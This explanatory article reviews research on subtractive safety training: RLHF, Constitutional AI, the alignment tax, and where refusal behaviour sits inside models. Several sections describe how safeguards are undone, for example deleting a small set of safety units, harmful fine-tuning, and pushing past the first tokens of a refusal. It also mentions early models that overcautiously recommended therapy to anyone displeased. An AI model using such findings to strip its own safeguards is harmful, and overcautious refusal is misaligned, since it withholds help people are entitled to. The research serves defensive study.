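# When safety training can assume capabilities are already in place

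## How safety training came to start from a finished, helpful model

Safety training teaches a language model not to give harmful answers, such as directions for a burglary or abuse aimed at the user. Developers usually leave it until late, when the model already knows a great deal and follows instructions well. Safety training of this kind is subtractive, meaning that it only removes or blocks unwanted behaviour. Developers who use it assume that the model already has the skills it needs and that removing the bad behaviour will not harm them. If they are wrong, the model may end up less useful than it was, or less safe than it looks.

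### From base model to helpful assistant

Training begins with pretraining. A neural network processes a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to get better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which holds a lot of knowledge but continues text and does not reliably answer requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories.

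Everything after pretraining is post-training, and the three steps that Ouyang and colleagues applied to GPT-3 still give its outline. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network to predict the rankings. That network, the reward model or preference model, gives each answer a score r. The gap between two scores translates into the chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

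P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The last step was reinforcement learning (RL). The model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for diverging too far from the SFT model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT. At the largest size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

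InstructGPT was not trained to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues trained it to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful, because they judged that the alternative needed difficult design decisions, which they left for later. In their tests, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when a prompt told it to be toxic, because it was better at following instructions. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), acknowledged that obedient models might be easier to misuse and listed reliable refusal as an open research problem.

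A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions but not to decline harmful ones. InstructGPT came close, although its contractors had some guidance about biased and toxic language. Developers still make helpful-only models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, mentions a helpful-only version without safeguards that exists during training, and outside testers may get a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. Anthropic tested automated influence campaigns on the helpful-only version, which makes sense because a refusal reveals little about how well a model could do the task.

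### Why developers separated the two goals

The split between helpfulness and harmlessness began with data collection. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues gathered two separate sets of human comparisons. For the helpfulness set, paid workers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two answers at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful answers, a practice known as red teaming, and picked the more harmful one. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

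The two sets conflicted, so a preference model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both fixed this. In RL, however, some early models went too far towards harmlessness and recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explained that harmlessness is much easier to learn than helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" scores well on nearly every red-team prompt, and a model only needs to recognise harmful requests to learn when to give it. They partly corrected the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

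The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness arose partly because workers always steered red-team conversations towards the worse answer, so the data held few examples of a good reply to a bad request. More recent evidence also suggests that the two goals are less clearly opposed. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on only one of the goals. The helpful model is better at recognising when a request deserves an answer, but the harmless model does better on several helpfulness tests designed to penalise answers that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise.

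Even so, having separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness made it convenient for developers to train a good assistant on helpfulness alone and address harm afterwards. This order could also save time and money. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, and developers have to collect new ones if they change the definition of harm. If a helpful model could produce the harmlessness data itself, they would avoid most of that work.

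### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started safety training from a finished, helpful model in *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic released that December. The paper is the clearest statement of this subtractive design, and its declared goal was to train "helpful and harmless assistants from purely helpful assistants". The method replaces human labels for harm with a constitution, a short list of principles in ordinary English, with 16 for each of the method's two stages.

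The first stage starts with a helpful-only model and a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model agrees and recommends a fictional app called "VeryEasyHack". The same model then receives a fixed instruction to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. In its critique, it writes that breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. It then receives a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the new answer, the model calls the hack an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and warns of legal trouble.

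The researchers then joined the original request to the rewritten answer and dropped the steps in between. The result had the same form as the original exchange, so they could run it through the procedure again. They did this four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and including them made little difference for large models. A preference model trained only on helpfulness scored the rewrites lower with each round.

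All of this depends on a model that can already follow instructions to find and fix faults in a text. Because that model writes the safety data, developers have a further reason to build its skills first. Deliberative alignment, a later method that trains models to reason about written safety policies before they answer, similarly depends on capable models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a strong reasoning model generates the reasoning and answers, with larger models producing safer examples. A reward model then filters the examples, and developers remove the policy text before training a weaker model on them.

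In the next step of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on data from the helpful-only model, rather than training the helpful-only model further. The data included four rewrites for each of 182,831 red-team prompts. A base model trained only on polite objections would have made a poor assistant, so they added 135,296 helpfulness prompts, with two answers each from the helpful-only model. If every sample went into training, that makes about 730,000 rewrites and 270,000 helpful answers, so more than a quarter of the examples taught the model to be useful. The resulting model was still less helpful than the helpful-only model.

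The second stage was RL with AI preferences. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each red-team prompt. Another model, usually a pretrained one, read both along with one of the principles and estimated which answer was less harmful. Those estimates became training data for a preference model, which supplied the reward. Here too, much of the data was about helpfulness. The preference data combined 182,831 AI judgements about harm with 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness, which made up about 43% of the total. Nearly half of the prompts in the RL runs were for helpfulness. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the final models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels for both goals, and they rarely gave evasive answers.

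The best-known recipe for removing harm from a helpful model included helpfulness training at both stages. Its success is good evidence that a helpful model can generate its own safety data, but much weaker evidence that a developer can train a finished model only on what to avoid without changing anything else.

Anthropic has partly moved away from the 2022 version. Its *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, describes a long document that explains its reasons, where the old one listed standalone principles. Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude models use it to write several kinds of training data. By that account, safety training is no longer a single step at the end, although the helpful-only version in the September system card shows that the older division between helpfulness and safety training remains.

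### The alignment tax

To find out whether safety training damages other abilities, researchers compare test scores. The alignment tax is a model's score before safety training minus its score after it, on the same tests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D_eval) − Φ(θ_safe; D_eval)

where θ_pre and θ_safe are the weights before and after, D_eval is the set of tests, and Φ is the score. A model that falls from 70 to 67 has paid a tax of three points. If the score goes up, the tax is negative, and the April 2022 Anthropic paper called that an alignment bonus.

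The term "alignment tax" was in use before anyone trained InstructGPT's successors to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the RL step, though reading comprehension and translation stayed below GPT-3's level. They worried that if aligned models were worse at tasks people care about, people would use unaligned ones instead.

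The measured effect of safety training on capabilities depends heavily on which model counts as "before". For subtractive safety training, the right baseline is the helpful model just before the safety step. The InstructGPT figures compare a base model with one trained mainly to be helpful, so they provide little evidence of how much capability a model loses by learning to refuse. In the April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues found the bonus by comparing raw base models with models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a gain from learning to follow instructions could easily hide a loss from learning to refuse. Sun and colleagues define their "before" as the pretrained model, but their experiments start from versions of Qwen and Llama that already follow instructions, which is closer to the right baseline.

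### Four claims inside the assumption

The assumption that safety training can treat skills as finished combines four claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. The skills exist before safety training starts.
2. Removing the unwanted behaviour leaves those skills intact.
3. The removal lasts when the model goes on to learn more.
4. Safe behaviour needs no skill that the model lacks.

The argument that a model's skills predate post-training starts from how little compute post-training uses. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while turning it into InstructGPT took 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. OpenAI argued that post-training, with under 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, could add little and mostly "unlocks" abilities that were hard to reach by careful prompting. InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages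 and answer questions about computer code, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data, and GPT-3 could do the same with enough careful prompting. The argument depends on a ratio measured for one model in 2022, and it weakens when a developer devotes a larger share of compute to post-training.

Bai and colleagues also tracked how far RL moved a model from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. A small change of size δ in the model's probabilities raises the KL divergence by an amount proportional to δ² and the reward by an amount proportional to δ, which gives the square root. The pattern suggests that most of the training consisted of small changes and worked much like drawing many answers from the original model and keeping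 the best. Such selection can only find answers the model could already give. The researchers offered this as a conjecture, and they called the line between teaching new skills and narrowing old behaviour "perhaps ill-defined".

It is less obvious that removal leaves skills intact, because the same weights serve every purpose. Sun and colleagues let g be the gradient of the model's error on some skill, the direction in which a change of weights increases that error fastest, and Δθ be the change in weights that safety training makes. The error on the skill then changes by approximately the inner product ⟨g, Δθ⟩. To a first approximation, the skill is unaffected when this product is zero, but ordinary safety training does nothing to keep it at zero. They present this interference as one source of the tax, along with poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals.

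Damage can also spread through what a model infers from its training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) warns that a rule such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations could teach Claude that it is the kind of entity that puts protecting itself ahead of meeting people's needs. The early models of 2022, which routinely responded to complaints by recommending therapy, had picked up something close to that rule by accident.

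The Constitutional AI experiments could not show whether the removal lasts, because their final stage trained both goals together and no further capability training followed. Researchers can test this by training for safety first and helpfulness afterward. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety gains in agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) largely survived later helpfulness training. Anthropic acknowledges, however, that training methods that work now might fail as models become more capable.

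The claim most often taken for granted is that a model already has the skills it needs to behave safely. This is plausible if being safe means refusing. Bai and colleagues, however, wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". Their models did not learn to do this, because the data showed what to avoid but almost never showed a skilled reply. Training that only removed harmful behaviour could not have taught them the skill. Askell and colleagues make a broader point, tracing unsafe behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, and a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. Removing behaviour can at best correct the first of these.

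Even when safety training starts from a finished, helpful model, it may have to add something. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) finds that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks is small or close to zero in base models and emerges during post-training. This is a preference rather than a skill, so a base model may well be able to tell a harmful request from a harmless one without favouring either. But if the preference is absent at the start, safety training has to build it as well as remove bad habits.

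## What theory and model internals say about removing behaviour but not skill

When a developer uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, an exact formula describes the best possible result. Under that formula, safety training changes only how often the model gives each answer, which is what subtractive safety training needs. Real training only approximates the formula. Researchers have looked inside small open models to see how safety training changes them in practice.

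### The ideal result of training

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training looks for the π that maximises

average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved, and β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. The probabilities have to sum to one, so a multiplier λ enforces that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

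r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and so

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

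Suppose a user asks for something risky. The helpful-only model complies 90% of the time, refuses 9%, and gives safe partial help 1%. The rewards for these responses are 0, 2 and 3, respectively, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Before | Reward | exp(r/β) | Before × exp(r/β) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.90 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Refuse | 0.09 | 2 | 54.6 | 4.91 | 0.50 |
| Safe partial help | 0.01 | 3 | 403.4 | 4.03 | 0.41 |

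Compliance falls tenfold. Halving β to 0.25 would cut it to about 0.05%, but no finite reward would bring it to zero. If competent and incompetent ways of complying all earn a reward of 0, the odds between any two of them stay the same, so when the model does comply, it is as competent as before. Training the new model with the opposite rewards (0, −2 and −3) would restore the original probabilities exactly.

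Under the formula, the safety tax is also zero on any prompt where every answer earns the same reward, because the factor exp(r/β) cancels and the probabilities of the answers stay the same. A safety reward that is the same for every answer to a maths question would therefore leave the model's maths unchanged.

Safe partial help has the highest reward but finishes behind refusal because it was rare at the start. If it had started at 0.01%, with compliance making up the difference, it would have ended at 0.7% and refusal at 84%. An answer that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Ideal RL therefore cannot produce a safe answer that requires a skill the model lacks. Bai and colleagues hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that talks people out of harmful plans. Its response is an answer of this kind if the starting model almost never gives it.

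### Where real training departs from the formula

A language model gives every possible answer some positive probability, because its last step, the softmax, gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a positive probability. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that many correct answers are so unlikely that sampling will practically never produce them. An answer with probability s appears at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is one in a million, 100,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing the answer, and RL cannot reward an answer that never appears.

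Tests of RL on reasoning tasks mostly support this account. Wu and colleagues gave hard graph-colouring puzzles to ProRL, a small model trained with RL, and to the model it started from. ProRL solved 96% on the first attempt and its starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts per puzzle both solved all of them. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting points and counted the problems that the RL model solved but the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. After subtracting the reverse cases, these problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four physics and maths sets. Most of the gain came from finishing within the length limit and from being right more reliably. Both studies used rewards for correct answers, and a safety reward might have different effects, but the training works in the same way.

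One of Wu and colleagues' results does not fit the formula. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, ideal training can only make a correct answer more likely. But one version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, and failed 175 that its starting model had solved. Some of those losses must be due to chance in sampling, but losses outnumbered gains in every model they compared.

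A likely cause is that the formula treats each prompt separately, with its own list of probabilities, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Sun and colleagues trace part of the alignment tax to the resulting interference and propose a remedy. They take the direction of weight change that would improve safety fastest and subtract the part that lies along directions important for general ability. They prove that, for small steps, what remains is the fastest way to improve safety without moving along those directions. Over longer training the important directions can shift, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes how this can steer seemingly harmless fine-tuning towards weights that safety depends on.

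Interference can also occur between two answers to the same prompt. Many training methods use pairs of answers and try to widen the gap between the preferred one and the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the resulting problem gradient entanglement. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small training step changes them in proportion to

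preferred answer: ‖g₊‖² − ⟨g₊, g₋⟩
other answer: ⟨g₊, g₋⟩ − ‖g₋‖²

If the inner product ⟨g₊, g₋⟩ of the gradients for the preferred and harmful answers is small, the preferred answer becomes more likely and the harmful one less likely. If it is large enough, both become more likely or both become less likely. The gap between them still widens, so the training objective improves, even though the harmful answer may have become more likely or the preferred one less likely.

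The formula also describes where training would end if it ran to convergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early. Developers therefore get a model partway to the ideal distribution, and they have to measure the damage to its other skills.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) avoids one of the formula's limits because its examples can come from outside the model. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the same dataset with SFT and with RL. On six maths tests, SFT never reduced the number of questions the model could solve within 256 attempts, while RL reduced it on four. If a safe answer requires a skill the model lacks, demonstrations are a more promising way to teach it than rewards.

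### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, a broader version of the idea that post-training adds little. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their main evidence was that 1,000 well-chosen examples could turn a base model into a strong assistant.

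Critics replied that many tasks need far more fine-tuning than that before scores stop improving. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) argues that the dispute persisted because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". The paper measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. The program can use the model's weights without counting them towards its length, but it has to contain everything else, including any training examples, prompts or weight changes. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

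Researchers tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on school maths, translation and following instructions, none of which measured safety. For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. Whether the skill was there before post-training depends on whether a skill counts as present when bringing it out takes a gigabyte of further information.

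In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested both safety and maths and found a clear difference between them. They took the base version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and froze everything except the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They then trained that layer to imitate the probabilities of Llama-2-Chat, the version Meta trained as an assistant. This training could change which words the model chose but not how it processed the text.

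| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Harm score (lower is safer) | School maths | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.84 | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model, new final layer | 1.00 | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat model | 1.00 | 23.0% | 68% |
| Base model, 2023 recipe | 4.63 | 5.8% | 42% |

Changing the final layer was enough to match the chat model on safety. In maths, it recovered about half of the chat model's gain at this size and about 60% at 13 billion parameters. In one wrong answer, to a question about the cost of pastries, the altered model set out the steps in the chat model's style and worked out three correct subtotals, but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

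So when the base model is given a blunt harmful request, its internal state already holds enough information for a simple final layer to choose a refusal. This is good evidence that this kind of safety needs no new skill. The altered model's maths score shows that it was not refusing everything, but Chen and colleagues did not report how it handled harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

The last row of the table weakens the original hypothesis as an account of safety. The 2023 recipe taught the base model to answer in a helpful style, and the model's harm score rose. Learning to refuse may only require learning a style, but the training examples have to include refusals.

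### Safety as a choice between fulfilling and refusing

Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, narrow the idea to safety alone. They reason that a model that can fulfil a malicious request must already have the knowledge to do so. On their view, safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing, along with a few stock ways of refusing.

The hypothesis assumes that the model learns the skills first. It also leaves out safe partial help, the answer with the highest reward in the worked example. It is about refusal, and it would not apply to a model that needs judgement to find a good option between refusing and fully complying.

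To test their hypothesis, Li and Kim compared a model's internal state after a harmful request alone with its state after the same request followed by the start of a refusal or of a compliant answer. In safety-trained models, the state after the request alone was closer to the refusal version. In models trained only to follow instructions, it was closer to the compliant version. The safety-trained models' internal state therefore already favoured refusal before they generated any text. Li and Kim acknowledge that this result is necessary for their hypothesis but does not prove it.

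If safety is a simple choice, a small part of the network might be enough to implement it. Li and Kim scored each unit (a neuron or channel) on its importance for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks. Units that mattered only for safety made up 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they deleted those units and gave the models no standing safety instructions, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 84% for Llama 2 and from 29% to 93% for Llama 3. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell by only 1.3 and 3.6 points, respectively.

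In Llama-2-7B-Chat, safety used far more of the network than the 1.3% of units that served it alone. About 71% of the units were "complex", meaning that they served both safety and ordinary tasks. Li and Kim write that safety relies on the 1.3% but is not built from those units alone. Removing them can therefore disable safety behaviour even though most of the units that contribute to it remain.

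Li and Kim's freezing experiment supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned the two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets, while holding some units fixed. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged highly harmful.

| Model and later training data | Before | Nothing frozen | Safety units and top 6% of complex units frozen | Safety units and all complex units frozen |
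|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

Freezing slowed but did not stop the loss of safety, and it worked much better in Llama 2 than in Llama 3. The best results came from also freezing all the complex units, which in Llama 2 meant freezing most of the network. If safety depended only on a small, separate group of units, freezing that group should have been enough. An earlier study by Wei and colleagues, which located safety in individual weights, found that freezing those weights did not protect the model at all.

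Li and Kim also tried to avoid the alignment tax by fine-tuning only the 20% of units that seemed to matter least in the original Llama 7B. They used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, rose from 9.2% to 13.4%, while fine-tuning the whole model lowered it to 8.8%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the restricted training raised the score only from 32.2% to 33.7%, while fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 37.8%. The experiment included no safety training. Li and Kim expect the result to carry over to safety training because they regard safety as a subset of alignment, but they did not test this.

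### Whether safety has a place of its own

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether alignment training moves a model's weights in directions specific to safety. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and extracted the directions that accounted for most of the difference. If these directions were specific to safety, a developer could protect them during later training and let the weights change in other directions.

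They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along these main directions. This preserved more of the maths gain than keeping an equally large random part, but also more of the harm. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect.

Removing the main alignment directions worked no better. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on maths data in which one in five examples was harmful. This raised the maths accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, from 74% to 81% and its harm score from 1.30 to 1.96 out of 5. When the researchers filtered out the alignment directions, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. The pattern held across five Llama and Qwen models, and also when they replaced the full alignment update with one from training on safe answers alone.

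They also compared the updates with each other and found that harmful updates overlapped most with maths updates. If safety had its own region, harmful training and safety training should instead have moved the weights within the same region, in opposite directions. In the models' internal activity, too, harmful prompts from two different sources sometimes had less in common with each other than with maths prompts.

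This result is compatible with Li and Kim's because the two studies measured different things. Li and Kim deleted units to find which ones refusal requires, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether any broad set of directions serves only safety. A model can depend on a few units for refusal even when safety training changed most of its weights. Li and Kim also found a large share of complex units, as one would expect from Ponkshe and colleagues' findings.

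The overlap measure in the subspace result averages over many directions, so a single direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts would barely affect it. The model could therefore still distinguish the two kinds of prompt even when the overlap is extensive.

Chen and colleagues showed that changing the final layer is enough to produce refusal, but they did not show that ordinary safety training changes only that layer. Li and Kim's comparison of Llama 2 before and after Meta's training suggests that it changes more. About 80% of the units that had served ordinary tasks in the base model were classed afterwards as complex, meaning that they served both safety and ordinary tasks. Part of that shift comes from the method, because Li and Kim had no safety category for the base model and so could not have classed any of its units as complex. Even so, it seems that developers could teach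 refusal with a very contained change, and that standard training makes a much wider one. The loss of other skills would then depend on how developers train the model, and would not be an unavoidable result of teaching it to refuse.

Researchers also may not be able to locate the safety units reliably. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran each of four published methods for finding these units with ten different sets of harmful prompts. They measured overlap by dividing the number of units (or weights) found with all ten sets by the number found with at least one. A score of 1 would mean every set led to the same units. For most settings of the three methods they could get to work, the score was between 0.28 and 0.72. After they removed units that also mattered for ordinary tasks, the score fell, in one case from 0.62 to 0.16.

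Ten random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have almost nothing in common, so even the low scores suggest a real shared core. But that core shrinks most when the useful units are removed, which again suggests that safety and usefulness rely on the same parts of the model. Li and colleagues did not test Li and Kim's method, so we don't know how stable the 1.3% is.

### Why safety training changes mainly the first words

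Safety training changes the start of a model's answer more than the rest. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured the KL divergence between an aligned Llama model and its base model at each token position in answers to harmful prompts. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. Chen and colleagues similarly found the largest differences in roughly the first ten tokens, where their new final layer could reproduce almost all of the change.

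*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that once an answer has begun with an apology and a refusal, even a base model will continue in the same vein. Training adjusts the weights most where the model predicts poorly, so most of the adjustment comes from the first few tokens of a refusal. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token in a pre-written refusal rose sharply after the opening and levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, but the paper's proof assumes probabilities close to 1.

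The same thing happens after a harmful opening, because the base model also continues that in a way that is consistent with it. If the model gets past the point where it would normally refuse, it produces the rest of the answer much as it would have before safety training.

Ideal reweighting would do somewhat better than training does in practice. Suppose that once the base model has started to comply, it stops and refuses one time in a thousand. With the rewards and β from the worked example, ideal training would raise this to about 5%. In practice, the model seldom produces such a recovery during training, and the usual examples of refusal do not contain one, so the model has little chance to learn to recover. Refusal is weak later in the answer partly because even ideal reweighting would leave recovery rare, and partly because actual training falls short of that ideal.

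Bach and colleagues looked for the unfinished part of safety training by listing tokens that the base model still favoured more than the aligned model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were openly harmful. The list alone is weak evidence, since any two models that differ at all will each favour some tokens more than the other. The researchers got more convincing evidence by making those tokens less likely at every step, which cut the success rate of attempts to push the model past its refusal from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most scores on ordinary tests moved by less than two points, though one toxicity test dropped by almost five. Safety training could evidently have gone further in that model without much loss of skill.

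### How far small open models can settle the question

The studies of safety units, directions and token positions used models with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters, many of them from the Llama 2 generation of 2023. Researchers chose them because this kind of work requires public weights. Li and colleagues list the effect of model size on their results as an open question. A larger model might keep safety and skill further apart because it has more room, or it might mix them more thoroughly.

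*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of evaluation and safety. It treats as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not a settled explanation, the idea that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. The tests are also narrow, consisting mostly of direct harmful requests in English, for which a stock refusal is a good answer. They reveal little about models that reason at length before answering or use tools to carry out tasks, where safe behaviour may take planning and judgement.

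Many of the comparisons also start from a base model, as the InstructGPT figures do, so they cannot isolate the effect of refusal training. Ponkshe and colleagues did some safety training of their own, but they too started it from base models. Usually only the companies that make large helpful-only models have the versions from just before and just after safety training.

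## What refusal training does to the scores of reasoning models

In 2022, OpenAI found that training GPT-3 with human feedback lowered some of its scores, and recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text back in. In 2025, researchers began to measure this loss, called the alignment tax, in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. One group found that training on 1,000 examples of refusal could erase all of a model's gains from learning to reason. Later experiments cut the loss to a few points or less, mainly by changing who wrote the safety examples and how training adjusted the weights.

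### Measurements on a small open model

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the alignment tax on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining data is public. They taught it to follow instructions and then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and they fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Their baseline was the model just before this stage, but the stage taught helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the loss cannot be attributed specifically to refusal training.

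Reading comprehension and translation fell steadily as the reward rose. Commonsense question answering improved at first and then fell too. The researchers tried stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and several other remedies. All of them reduced the tax but also gave up some of the reward. The best trade-off came from simply averaging the weights from before and after:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

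where α is between 0 and 1. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger open model, a version of this with a different α for different layers improved every score slightly. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9. If restoring some of the old weights improves both alignment and skill, part of the tax was damage that bought nothing.

Lin and colleagues also tried OpenAI's remedy of replaying pretraining data. They replayed up to four times as much pretraining data as they had alignment data, but averaging still did better on two of three benchmarks. They suggest that the replayed text, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small a sample.

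### The Safety Tax study

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer trains a model to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. Their main test case was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from the ordinary assistant model Qwen-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned all of s1.1-32B's weights for five passes through one of two datasets, each pairing 1,000 harmful questions with refusals.

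In the first set, DirectRefusal, the same thought precedes every refusal, "I should not answer this question!" The second is a sample from SafeChain, a dataset in which the model reasons at length about the request before declining. In one example, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations. The model considers why someone might ask, the relevant law and the potential harm, and then drafts a polite refusal.

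Huang and colleagues tested reasoning with AIME24 (a mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (competition-style maths problems). They tested safety with 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, using a moderation model to count the harmful answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
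| Starting model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoned refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model almost perfectly safe on this test, but worse on every reasoning test than before it learned to reason. Training on refusals that included reasoning preserved most of the gain in accuracy, but left the model nearly twice as harmful as the starting model.

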